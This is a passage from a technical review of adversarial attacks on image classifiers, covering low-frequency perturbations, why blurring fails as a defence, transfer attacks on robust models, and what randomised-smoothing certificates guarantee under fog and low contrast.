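Sharma and colleagues mainly attacked an Inception-ResNet network with ensemble adversarial training, which trains a network partly on adversarial examples made from other networks. The competition's top four defences all included this network and put a preprocessor in front of their classifiers. One preprocessor was a trained denoiser, one resized and padded the image at random, one sheared, shifted, zoomed and rotated it, and one applied median smoothing. For comparison, Sharma and colleagues also attacked NASNet, which had no defence.

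The low-frequency mask beat the other three masks in every setting. The random masks left a search space of the same size, so a smaller space can't explain the advantage. The comparison with the unrestricted attack was more mixed:

| Attack setting | Low-frequency attack compared with unrestricted |
|---|---|
| Directly on the adversarially trained network, any wrong label, 1 step | more successful |
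| Same, 10 steps | about equal |
| Same, particular wrong label, 10 steps | more successful |
| Made on that network, then used with a preprocessor in front | much more successful |
| Made on other networks, any wrong label, defended target | much more successful |
| Made on other networks, particular wrong label, defended target | neither succeeds |
| Directly on the undefended network | less successful |
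| Made on undefended networks, undefended target | no more successful |

Low-frequency attacks were roughly as effective on defended networks as on the undefended one. The defences mainly weakened the unrestricted attack. The denoiser from the winning entry added no protection against low-frequency attacks, even when the attacker had to make the network predict one particular label out of 1,000.

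People could see the low-frequency perturbations made with 128 × 128 or fewer coefficients and a limit of 16/255, although the objects remained recognisable. Sharma and colleagues considered perturbations of the same ℓ∞ size imperceptible when their frequencies were unrestricted, and argued that the ℓ∞ norm is a poor measure of visibility.

The advantage also disappeared on CIFAR-10. There they attacked the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues with a limit of 8/255 and 10 steps. The success rates, in per cent, were:

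| Coefficients kept per channel | Direct attack | Made on another adversarially trained network | Made on a naturally trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 (all) | 54.6 | 38.1 | 14.4 |
| 24 × 24 | 48.1 | 33.1 | 14.4 |
| 16 × 16 | 46.4 | 28.8 | 14.4 |
| 8 × 8 | 37.0 | 25.4 | 14.4 |
| 4 × 4 | 26.5 | 20.0 | 14.0 |

The direct attack weakened with each cut to its frequency band, but the low frequencies did far more damage than their number would suggest. The network misclassifies 12.9% of the images without an attack, and the success rates appear to include those errors. With them subtracted, an attack restricted to the lowest quarter of the coefficients causes about 80% as many errors as the full attack, and one restricted to the lowest sixteenth causes 58% as many.

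Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference from ImageNet to the small size of CIFAR-10 images, which leaves little room for a varied spectrum. But they also changed the defence. For CIFAR-10 they used the method of Mądry and colleagues, which trains on attacks against the current network. These attacks are a much harder test than examples made from other networks, so the stronger defence could explain the result just as well.

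### How a restricted attack can beat an unrestricted one

It seems odd that removing options from an attacker could ever help. If S is the norm ball and B is the set of perturbations inside the band, then

max over δ ∈ S ∩ B of L(x + δ) ≤ max over δ ∈ S of L(x + δ)

An ideal unrestricted attack is at least as strong as any band-limited one of the same size. A band-limited attack can do better only if the unrestricted search missed the best perturbation, or if the attacker made the perturbation on one network and used it on another.

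A linear approximation estimates how much restricting an attack to a frequency band weakens it. A small perturbation δ raises the loss by about g·δ, where g is the gradient of the loss. The best ℓ2 perturbation of size ε raises it by ε‖g‖, and the best one inside the band raises it by ε‖g_B‖, where g_B is the part of the gradient inside the band. The ratio is the square root of the band's share of the gradient's energy. With the 128 × 128 mask, if the gradient's energy is equal at all frequencies, the band's share is 18.3% and the restricted attack achieves √0.183, or 43%, of the full increase in loss. If 90% of the energy is inside the band, it achieves 95%. Low-frequency attacks should therefore lose a lot of strength on naturally trained networks, whose gradients contain many high frequencies, and much less on adversarially trained ones. This agrees with the results of the direct attacks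 by Sharma and colleagues, although those used the ℓ∞ norm and steps too large for the approximation to be exact.

Restricting an attack to low frequencies can still make a good perturbation easier to find. In direct attacks on the defended network, the low-frequency attack did better than the unrestricted one at one step. By ten steps, the unrestricted attack had enough steps to succeed, and the low-frequency attack kept its advantage only in the harder attack, which had to produce a particular wrong label.

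Restricting the search to low frequencies helps more when an attacker can't see inside the network and has to estimate the gradient by querying it. *GSBAᴷ* (2025), such an attack, draws its random test perturbations from only the lowest 6.25% of the cosine coefficients. For a 224 × 224 colour image, this reduces the search from 150,528 dimensions to 9,408. If an attacker measures the slope of the loss along q random, perpendicular directions in a d-dimensional space, the measurements capture an average share q/d of the gradient's energy. If the attacker searches only a band with d′ dimensions that holds a share s of that energy, the average becomes s·q/d′. When d′ is a sixteenth of d, this is 16s times as much, so a band holding half of the energy gives an eightfold improvement. A random sixteenth of the frequencies would hold about a sixteenth of the energy and give no improvement.

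Attacks that transfer between networks exploit weaknesses the networks share, and some of these seem to be at low frequencies. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) produces perturbations through an image generator's decoder, and their energy is tightly concentrated near zero frequency. They transfer well across architectures, but frequency may not be the only reason, because the decoder imposes more structure than smoothness alone. The most vulnerable frequency also differs between networks. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), perturbing only the cosine frequency to which a ResNet-50 was most sensitive raised the success rate on that network by 8.5% with 50 queries. The same strategy lowered the success rate by 21% on a vision transformer for which the frequency had not been chosen.

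Some models are vulnerable to attacks in more than one frequency band. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports attacks on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, using 400 samples and a perturbation limit of 8/255. The low-frequency attack succeeded 79.0% of the time, and the high-frequency and unrestricted attacks were also highly effective.

### Does the weak band depend on the dataset?

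Maiya and colleagues argue that the vulnerable frequencies depend on the dataset, and that adversarial examples are neither a high-frequency nor a low-frequency phenomenon. They attacked classifiers, mostly ResNet-18s, one cosine frequency at a time on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a version of ImageNet with smaller images and fewer classes. They limited perturbations to an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on the other two datasets.

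On CIFAR-10, the naturally trained network was most vulnerable to high-frequency attacks, and the adversarially trained one to low-frequency attacks. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, adversarial training improved robustness across the whole spectrum, but the relative vulnerability of the different frequencies stayed much the same.

A second measurement gave similar results. Maiya and colleagues took the gradient of the network's highest class score with respect to the perturbation, and averaged its cosine transform over many images. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training moved the largest values from high frequencies to low ones. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, the largest values were already at low and middle frequencies, and adversarial training concentrated them further. The pattern held for another convolutional network, VGG-16, and for ℓ2 attacks. It also held when they shrank the TinyImageNet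 and ImageNet images, which suggests that image size doesn't explain why CIFAR-10 behaved differently.

The datasets also differ in how much a classifier needs low frequencies to recognise objects. Maiya and colleagues trained networks on images after randomly removing 90% of the components in the lowest quarter of frequencies. Accuracy on normal images fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 classifier can evidently get most of the information it needs from higher frequencies, so ordinary training does little to prevent it from relying on them.

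The frequencies that attacks use depend on the architecture as well as the dataset. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, compared convolutional networks and vision transformers on the same datasets. Attacks on the convolutional networks worked mainly through middle and high frequencies, while attacks on the transformers worked mainly through low and middle ones. Maiya and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, so their rule may not hold for other architectures.

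### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies' CIFAR-10 results can both be true of the same network. Sharma and colleagues found that low-frequency attacks did less damage than unrestricted ones, and Maiya and colleagues found that low-frequency attacks did more damage than high-frequency ones.

The ImageNet results do conflict. Sharma and colleagues found that adversarial training gave little protection at low frequencies, whereas Maiya and colleagues found that it improved robustness at all frequencies. The main reason is probably that the defences differed in strength. Sharma and colleagues tested ensemble adversarial training, which generates only some of its adversarial examples on the network being trained. The rest come from other, fixed networks, which may not share that network's remaining weaknesses. Maiya and colleagues used "free" adversarial training, which generates all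 its examples on the current network, as Mądry and colleagues' method does, but needs less computation.

In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested 13 black-box attacks against adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, with perturbations limited to 4/255. LGV, one of the strongest attacks built on substitute networks, succeeded 87.39% of the time against an undefended network and 2.17% of the time against an adversarially trained network from 2020. LGV isn't specifically a low-frequency attack, so this evidence is indirect.

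Sharma and colleagues also allowed larger changes, up to 16/255, which is four times the limit Maiya and colleagues used on ImageNet. A network may resist small low-frequency changes and still fail under larger ones. The difference in size also explains why Maiya and colleagues describe low-frequency perturbations on the larger datasets as imperceptible, while Sharma and colleagues found them plainly visible.

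The two studies also used different attacks and different definitions of "low". Sharma and colleagues used one or ten steps of a momentum attack, while Maiya and colleagues used PGD and a band-limited version of AutoAttack. Maiya and colleagues divided frequencies into the 64 of an 8 × 8 pixel block, as JPEG does, and counted about half of them as low. Sharma and colleagues' narrowest mask kept only waves longer than about 19 pixels, nearly all of which belong to the lowest few of those 64 frequencies. A weakness limited to very smooth changes could therefore look much smaller in Maiya and colleagues' study.

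Neither study varied these factors one at a time. Sharma and colleagues also left open whether low-frequency robustness is inherently difficult or whether training attacks contain too few low frequencies. Training on low-frequency attacks could help answer this question.

### The spectrum of a successful attack

An unrestricted attack can use any frequency, so its spectrum can also show where a network is weak. In the linear approximation, the best ℓ2 perturbation is proportional to the gradient, so its spectrum matches the network's sensitivity spectrum. Yin and colleagues ran PGD on CIFAR-10 classifiers and averaged the Fourier amplitudes of the successful perturbations. The resulting spectrum was nearly flat for the naturally trained network, while for the adversarially trained network it was dominated by low frequencies and resembled the spectrum of a photograph.

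Yin and colleagues warn that the frequency spectrum of adversarial perturbations depends on how the attacker builds them. A spectrum measured on PGD examples describes the perturbations PGD finds, and other successful perturbations may have quite different spectra.

Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2026, using 20 steps of PGD and scaling each spectrum to run from 0 to 1. Besides a standard and an adversarially trained classifier, they tested a linear classifier that uses the internal features of a diffusion model. On CIFAR-10, attacks on the linear classifier, like those on the adversarially trained one, contained less high-frequency energy than attacks on the standard one. On ImageNet, the standard classifier was less sensitive to high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart, which supports the view that the dataset matters. It was still the most sensitive of the three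 ImageNet classifiers to middle frequencies.

Because these spectra are scaled, they show which frequencies a classifier is most vulnerable to, but not how vulnerable it is. An adversarially trained network can have a spectrum concentrated at low frequencies simply because training has removed most of its high-frequency weaknesses. Its low-frequency weakness may have shrunk too, as the ImageNet results of Maiya and colleagues suggest.

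A low-frequency spectrum does not make a classifier robust either. The classifier built on diffusion features withstood small attacks better than the standard network, but Huang and colleagues found that it still needed adversarial training to be competitive. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) tested networks that favoured particular spatial frequencies, using PGD with limits from 1/255 to 7/255 on a 50-class version of ImageNet. All were about as robust as the baseline network or less robust.

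### Why blurring the image is no defence

If attacks on ordinary networks contain many high frequencies, removing those frequencies from every input could be an easy defence, and it does help against an attacker who doesn't expect it. Chen and colleagues made adversarial versions of CIFAR-10 images that reduced the accuracy of standard convolutional networks to zero, then passed the images through a low-pass filter. With the best cut-off, the networks' accuracy recovered to about 40%, far below their accuracy on clean images.

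An attacker who knows about a filter can search among the frequencies it keeps. For this reason, Yin and colleagues do not expect JPEG compression, which several researchers had proposed as a defence, to stop a determined attacker. Their heat maps show that a naturally trained network is vulnerable at nearly all frequencies, so a filter leaves many weaknesses. The median smoothing and denoising used in the 2017 competition failed in the same way.

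A filter can still force an attacker to make larger changes to the image. Nie and colleagues studied CLIP, a model that is trained to match pictures with text and can classify images without training on the particular classes. Without any defence, CLIP was much more sensitive to middle and high frequencies than to low ones. An attack limited to low frequencies needed a size of about 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack of 2/255, and it left conspicuous wavy patterns. Making the attack visible is useful only if a person will look at the image. Filtering also helps an adversarially trained network less, because attacks on it already have more of their energy at low frequencies.

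### Attacks on current robust models

The best classifiers are now far more robust than those of 2017. Huang and colleagues report that a ConvNeXt network trained on real and generated images reaches 56.42% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, with perturbations limited to 4/255. A low-frequency attack with the same limit could lower that figure only by finding perturbations that AutoAttack missed.

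The most striking recent result on attacks that transfer between networks comes from Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026), in *Frame the adversary*. They build perturbations from Gabor functions, which are small patches of stripes that fade out at the edges. Unlike a full grating, a Gabor function has both a frequency and a place in the image. Kouni and colleagues made attacks on one network, tried them on others and averaged the success rates. The robust models came from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers. The rates, in per cent, were:

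| Attack | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, robust | CIFAR-100, standard | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor attack | 74.5 | 63.4 | 96.5 | 85.1 |
| AutoAttack | 33.6 | 30.9 | 90.1 | 44.4 |
| Fourier-based PGD | 32.8 | 32.1 | 74.2 | 46.0 |

The Gabor attack appears to be about twice as effective as the others on robust models, but its changes aren't held to the same limit. AutoAttack and the Fourier-based attack kept every pixel change within 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-100. The Gabor attack searched an ellipsoid with the same volume as the set those limits define, but in many dimensions an ellipsoid of that volume allows much larger changes to individual pixels. A sphere of the same volume has a radius of about 0.48ε√n, where ε is the per-pixel limit and n is the number of pixel values. For a 224 × 224 colour image and ε = 4/255, the radius is about 2.9, enough to change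 a single value across the entire brightness range. An ellipsoid extends further than the sphere along its longest axes.

A classifier's accuracy under attack can depend heavily on the shape of the set of permitted perturbations. Huang and colleagues' ConvNeXt classifier has 56.42% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of 4/255 but only 47.64% under ℓ2 attacks of norm 2, although the ℓ∞ limit allows ℓ2 norms of up to 6.1. Part of the Gabor attack's success may likewise come from perturbations that the robust models were not trained to resist.

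Comparing the two attacks that obey the same limit gives a fairer measure of what a frequency-based search adds. On robust models, the Fourier-based attack transferred only 1.2 points better than AutoAttack on ImageNet and 1.6 points better on CIFAR-100. AutoAttack is also a fairly weak baseline for transfer, because its designers built it to break the network it is run on, not to transfer to others.

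The choice of substitute network seems to matter more than whether the attack is restricted to low frequencies, and attackers do better with a substitute whose weaknesses resemble the target's. Djilani and colleagues report that the BASES attack, which combines several substitute networks with queries to the target, succeeded against the most robust ImageNet models 1.26% of the time. When the substitutes included recent robust models, its success rate rose to 12.55%. Averaged over all attacks and targets, robust substitutes raised the success rate by 6.49 percentage points.

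None of these recent evaluations repeats the comparison of low, middle, high and random masks on current robust ImageNet models. These models may well still be most vulnerable to low frequencies. But AutoAttack's results suggest that the best ImageNet model would classify more than half of the images correctly even under a perfect low-frequency attack within the usual limit of 4/255. Larger smooth changes exceed that limit, so robust accuracy at 4/255 is a poor guide to how the same classifier would perform in fog.

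## What does a randomised-smoothing certificate guarantee, and what does it leave out?

A randomised-smoothing certificate guarantees that the classifier's answer for an image won't change if the image is altered by less than a certain ℓ2 distance. The guarantee applies equally at all spatial frequencies and holds against attacks not yet invented. But it covers only small changes, and even a modest brightening of the whole image exceeds the limit. The certificate also doesn't show that the answer is correct.

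### From noisy copies to a radius

Randomised smoothing starts from an ordinary network f, the base classifier, and builds a smoothed classifier g. To label an image x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of x, runs f on each copy and returns the most frequent label. In the ideal case of infinitely many copies,

g(x) = the class c with the largest P( f(x + ε) = c ), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

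Earlier researchers had proved guarantees for classifiers of this kind, but with smaller radii than necessary. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter found the largest radius that the voting probabilities allow. If f gives the leading class with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB, then g(x + δ) = g(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

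R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.25, a vote of 90% to 10% gives a radius of 0.32, and a vote of 99% to 1% gives 0.58.

The theorem holds for a network f of any size or design, which is why smoothing could certify classifiers on full-size ImageNet images in 2019, when no other certified defence could. The certified radius is useful only if f recognises noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained f with Gaussian augmentation at the same σ. The same kind of training reduced ordinary classifiers' accuracy in fog and at low contrast.

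### Why the bound holds

The argument is simplest with two classes, A and B. Suppose f returns A for a share pA of the noisy copies of x. Adding δ to the image shifts every noisy copy by δ, and the smoothed label stays A if f still returns A for more than half of them. Because f's output isn't known at every point, Cohen and colleagues look for the worst case among all functions that return A with probability pA around x.

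The worst function answers B wherever the shift increases the density of the cloud the most. At a point z, the ratio of the new density to the old one is exp(a·δᵀz + b), where a is a positive constant and b another constant. The ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ, so the worst function has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with B on the far side. To leave a share pA of the original cloud on the near side, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(pA) away from x. After the shift, the share of A answers is

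Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

The lower bound on the top class's share, Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(pA). With more than two classes, the runner-up's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖₂/σ), and the certified radius R is the size of δ at which the two shares could become equal.

As explained earlier, a classifier can tolerate noise much larger than an image's distance to the decision boundary, and that distance gives the error rate under noise. Randomised smoothing applies the same geometry in reverse and uses the error rate to calculate a safe distance. At σ = 0.25, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a norm of about 14, while the certified radii are below 1.

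R is the exact distance to the decision boundary for a two-class linear classifier, but for a deep network it is only a lower bound and can be loose. Cohen and colleagues construct an example in which g predicts the same class for every input, yet the certified radius can be made arbitrarily close to zero.

They also prove that pA and pB alone cannot guarantee robustness beyond R. For any perturbation δ with ℓ2 norm greater than R, there is a base classifier with the same pA and pB for which g's prediction changes. The perturbations that these two probabilities can certify as safe therefore form exactly an ℓ2 ball.

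### Estimating the vote

In practice, pA must be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the leading class, then 100,000 fresh copies to count how often f returns it. Reusing the first batch would bias the estimate towards a class that led there by chance. A standard confidence interval turns the count into a lower bound on pA that fails with probability at most α = 0.001. They then assign all the remaining probability to a single runner-up, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(pA), with the lower bound in place of pA.

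*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this shortcut is safe but sometimes gives a smaller radius than the full formula. With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.6 and pB = 0.1, the full formula gives a radius of 0.19 and the shortcut gives 0.06. If the lower bound on pA is one half or less, the shortcut gives no radius and the procedure abstains.

Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Predicting a label without a radius takes much less computation. The prediction procedure abstains when the top class's lead could be due to chance. On ImageNet, it abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 noisy copies of each image, and on 1% when it used 10,000.

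An attacker can exploit abstention without leaving the certified ball. A change slightly shorter than R may leave the correct class so narrowly ahead in the ideal vote that a finite sample can't confirm its lead, and the classifier abstains. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) warns that an attacker who repeatedly forces abstentions can make a system rely permanently on its fallback, such as a human reviewer.

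The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) describes a two-class classifier, built to exploit rounding, that labels all of the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly and receives a certificate of radius 3 for each. These certificates are false, because each image has an adversarial example within distance 1. Since the classifier was designed to produce this failure, the example shows a risk from dishonest vendors more than from ordinary networks.

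### How large can the radius be?

Sampling puts a ceiling on the radius. Even if all N noisy copies receive the same label, the lower bound on pA is only α^(1/N), so

largest possible R = σ · Φ⁻¹( α^(1/N) )

With N = 100,000 noise samples and a failure probability of α = 0.001, the largest certifiable radius is 3.81σ, or about 0.95 for σ = 0.25. Taking more samples increases it very little, since reaching 4σ requires about 220,000.

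Adding more noise increases the maximum radius that can be certified but lowers accuracy. The accuracies below are from Cohen and colleagues on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The last column gives the largest uniform brightening, in steps of 1/255, that stays within the maximum radius.

| σ | Largest possible radius | Accuracy, no perturbation | Certified at radius 0.5 | Certified at radius 1.0 | Brightening covered |
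|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 83 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 77 | 42 | 0 | 4.4 |
| 0.50 | 1.91 | 66 | 43 | 22 | 8.8 |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 47 | 34 | 22 | 17.5 |

The certified columns give certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the one listed. For σ = 0.25, the zero at radius 1.0 comes from the ceiling on the certified radius and does not mean that an attack of that size would always succeed.

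### One number for a whole test set

Researchers often summarise these results by the average certified radius, or ACR. For M test images xᵢ with true labels yᵢ,

ACR = (1/M) · Σ R(xᵢ) · 1[ g(xᵢ) = yᵢ ]

The factor 1[…] equals 1 if the predicted label is correct and 0 otherwise, so a wrong prediction counts as a radius of zero. Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) specify this in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, an earlier version of their corruption study. The ACR also equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

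The average certified radius (ACR) can be higher for a less useful classifier. The CIFAR-10 results of Cohen and colleagues give an ACR of roughly 0.4 for σ = 0.25 and 0.5 for σ = 0.5, although the classifier with more noise is 11 points less accurate on clean images. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that even a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large ACR. To illustrate, a classifier that always answers "frog" is right on a tenth of CIFAR-10. Its answer never changes, so each frog gets the maximum radius of 3.81σ and the ACR is 0.38σ. At σ = 2 that is 0.76, which is higher than the ACR of either of Cohen and colleagues' classifiers.

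The same paper finds that existing training methods raise the ACR while consistently making classifiers less robust on hard images. It recommends reporting the distribution of pA over the test images instead of the ACR. Images corrupted by fog or low contrast are likely to be among the hard ones, so a higher ACR on clean images is weak evidence of robustness to these corruptions.

### All frequencies get the same allowance

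Parseval's theorem shows what the certified ball looks like in terms of frequency. If δ̂ₖ is the coefficient of δ at frequency k in a suitably scaled Fourier transform, then

‖δ‖₂² = Σ |δ̂ₖ|²

so the condition ‖δ‖₂ < R is the same as Σ |δ̂ₖ|² < R². Every frequency enters this sum with the same weight. A change can put its entire allowance into one broad wave, one fine wave or any mixture, and the guarantee is the same.

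No low-frequency attack inside the certified radius can change the label. The certificate guarantees this without searching for attacks, whereas a failed attack doesn't rule out a smooth perturbation that the search missed.

The true safe region around an image need not be a ball. A smoothed classifier may withstand fine noise far beyond the certified radius R but smooth shading only slightly beyond it. The certified ball has to fit inside the safe region in every direction, so R can be no larger than the distance to the nearest failure, whatever its frequency, and the certificate doesn't identify that frequency.

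As in the heat map, perturbations of equal energy can differ in visual effect. A wave of norm 0.95 in a single 32 × 32 channel has an amplitude of about 0.04 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and weather and lighting routinely change the shading by much more.

### Brightening a picture by a tenth

Suppose someone brightens a 32 × 32 colour image by 0.1, so that each of its 3,072 values rises by a tenth of the full range (ignoring pixels that are already close to white). The picture looks a little lighter, and its meaning is unchanged. The ℓ2 norm of the change is

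0.1 · √3072 ≈ 5.5

This is nearly six times the largest radius available at σ = 0.25. Certifying it by sampling alone at that σ would take about 10¹⁰⁹ noisy copies, all given the same label. With 100,000 copies, σ would have to be about 1.45, so the typical noise in each pixel would exceed the full range from black to white.

Lowering the contrast has a similar effect. If the pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, halving the contrast changes the image by a norm of 0.5 × 0.25 × √3072, or about 6.9, so a maximum radius of 0.95 covers a contrast reduction of only about 7%.

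A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so brightening each by 0.1 changes the image by about 39 in ℓ2 norm. Even at σ = 1, the largest possible certified radius is about a tenth of that.

Higher resolution brings larger radii, because people and networks can recognise a larger picture through more noise. Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this. If a classifier first averages each 2 × 2 block of pixels, the averaging halves the noise, so the same vote is possible with twice the σ, which doubles the radius. But the norm of a given brightening also doubles, because there are four times as many pixels. The certificate therefore covers the same amount of brightening as at the lower resolution.

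The brightening example also shows how to convert an ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius, because shifting every value by the same amount produces the largest ℓ2 norm that an ℓ∞ limit allows. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 0.95 covers all changes of up to about 4/255 per value, roughly half the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

Newer certificates try to cover regions of other shapes. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) describes examples, including certificates for named families of transformations and certificates for ellipsoids fitted to the local geometry of the data.

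### What happens outside the ball

The theorem doesn't apply to a brightened image beyond the radius, but the classifier may still label it correctly. For instance, Yin and colleagues' classifier trained with Gaussian augmentation was nearly as accurate on brightened images as on clean ones, although a brightening of 0.1 is well beyond any radius that smoothing could certify at comparable noise levels. Experiments are needed to determine whether a smoothed classifier stays accurate under a given large change.

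The brightened or foggy picture can also have a certificate of its own. A camera in fog never records the clear scene, so the procedure adds noise to the foggy image and certifies a ball around that. A later proof of the smoothing theorem, which Cohen and colleagues mention, limits how quickly the radius can change between two images. It shows that Φ⁻¹(pA) changes by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ, which gives

R(x + δ) ≥ R(x) − ‖δ‖₂

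An image with a certified radius of 0.8 keeps a radius of at least 0.5 after a faint haze of norm 0.3 is added. These are exact radii, and estimates from samples vary a little. For fog that changes the image by a norm of 5.5, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing, so the foggy image may have a large radius, a small one or the wrong label.

Sun and colleagues measured these second certificates and found that they shrink most under low-frequency corruptions. Their version of the Fourier heat map shows the same measurement for images with a single added wave of norm 4, which is too large for any certificate at σ = 0.25 to cover. A low value in a cell means that predictions are weak or wrong on images containing that wave, but it is not evidence that any clean-image certificate has failed.

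A certified accuracy measured on clean test images can't be assumed to hold for images taken in bad weather. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* points out that such a statistic holds only if the images the classifier receives in use come from the same distribution as the test images. Certifying each image as it arrives avoids this problem, but it makes predictions slower and abstentions more frequent.

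### Certificates for wrong answers

A smoothed classifier can also certify a wrong label, because the radius depends on how consistently the noisy copies receive the same label, whether or not that label is correct. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier gave a wrong label on 30% of clean images and abstained on only 1%. When researchers compute an ACR, they can set the radii for wrong labels to zero because they have the true labels, which a user does not know.

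Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a certificate as a bound on the distance to the nearest image with a different predicted class. They give the example of a noisy classifier that ignores its input and predicts the same class 75% of the time. At σ = 0.25, every image gets a certificate with a radius of 0.17, but the certificate gives no evidence about whether the predicted label is correct.

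An attacker can create this situation deliberately. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) searched for changes to an image that made the base classifier give the same wrong answer on many noisy copies of it. They penalised conspicuous features, such as rough texture and shifts in colour, instead of limiting the ℓ2 size of the change. This produced large, smooth changes in brightness that looked fairly natural.

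The attack nearly always found a wrong label for images on which the smoothed classifier had not abstained. On CIFAR-10, the wrong labels had larger certified radii on average than the original images, with means of 0.65 for attacked images and 0.47 for natural ones at σ = 0.5. On ImageNet, the two means were about equal at σ = 0.25, and at σ = 0.5 the mean was smaller for attacked images (0.38) than for natural ones (0.61). The paper's text describes the attacked radii as larger on average without noting this exception. On CIFAR-10, the attack also worked against a smoothed classifier with adversarial training, with means of 0.65 for attacked images and 0.60 for natural ones.

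None of this violates the theorem, as Ghiasi and colleagues stress. Two certified balls with different labels can't overlap, so an attacked image with radius R₂ must lie at least R₁ + R₂ from a natural image with radius R₁ and a different label. For the mean CIFAR-10 radii at σ = 0.5, that minimum is about 1.1. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 moves the image five times as far, so an attacker can make a smooth change larger than the minimum without making the picture look very different.

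The attack is not a clean test of low-frequency weakness, because its smoothness penalty steers the search towards low frequencies (people notice rough texture) and Ghiasi and colleagues did not run an equally large high-frequency attack for comparison. It does show that large smooth changes can mislead a certified classifier without lowering its apparent confidence or invalidating any certificate. Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, later achieved the same result on ImageNet with smaller and less visible changes, even when a diffusion model cleaned up the noisy copies first.

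### Is a certificate still worth having?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security", because users will mistake a guarantee of stability for a guarantee of correctness. Publishing the radii may also help attackers. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) reports an attack that uses certificates to reduce the median size of adversarial changes by more than 10%.

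Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee improves security to some extent, but think that a false sense of safety could outweigh the benefit. They object mostly to how people present and use certificates. A certificate guarantees that an attack will fail if the image starts out correctly classified and the attacker can only change it by less than R. An empirical defence can't guarantee this. The guarantee is weakest where nobody controls the size of the change, as is normal with weather.

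One possible remedy is to detect attacked images. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a detector with its own certificate. The detector rejects images with a small margin, which is the top class's lead in score over the next class. If the classifier's scores change at a limited rate as the image changes, an attack that crosses the decision boundary with a small ℓ2 perturbation must leave the image near that boundary, where the margin is small.

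On a standard CIFAR-10 network, the detector rejected every successful within-budget attack that Zhang and colleagues tried, and 62% to 82% of those rejections carried a formal certificate. But at a budget of 0.5, one version of the detector also rejected 93.6% of clean images, or 32.2% when the network had been trained adversarially.

Zhang and colleagues make no claim about changes larger than the budget, which leaves out fog and large smooth attacks. Spoofed certificates are probably particularly hard for this kind of detector to catch, because it looks for small margins. The attacker has pushed the image deep into the region of the wrong class, where the margin is likely to be large.

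## Why do smoothed classifiers lose certified robustness under fog and low contrast?

Much of the loss seems to occur because fog and low contrast make a picture fainter, while the noise that randomised smoothing adds stays just as strong. Training on Gaussian noise probably adds to the loss, because it makes the network rely on coarse patterns, which smooth changes such as fog disturb. How much each cause contributes is uncertain, because Sun and colleagues, who made the main measurements, did not vary them separately.

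### Certified radii on corrupted images

Sun and colleagues certified the corrupted pictures themselves, not the clean originals. Their baseline for CIFAR-10 was a ResNet-110, a 110-layer convolutional network, trained with Gaussian augmentation and smoothed at σ = 0.25. They certified 500 images for each corruption at each severity, using 100,000 noisy copies of every image. For ImageNet they used a ResNet-50, σ = 0.5 and 350 images. The average certified radii (ACRs) were:

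| Test images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.461 | 0.600 |
| High-frequency corruptions | 0.435 | 0.385 |
| Mid-frequency corruptions | 0.353 | 0.228 |
| Low-frequency corruptions | 0.301 | 0.155 |

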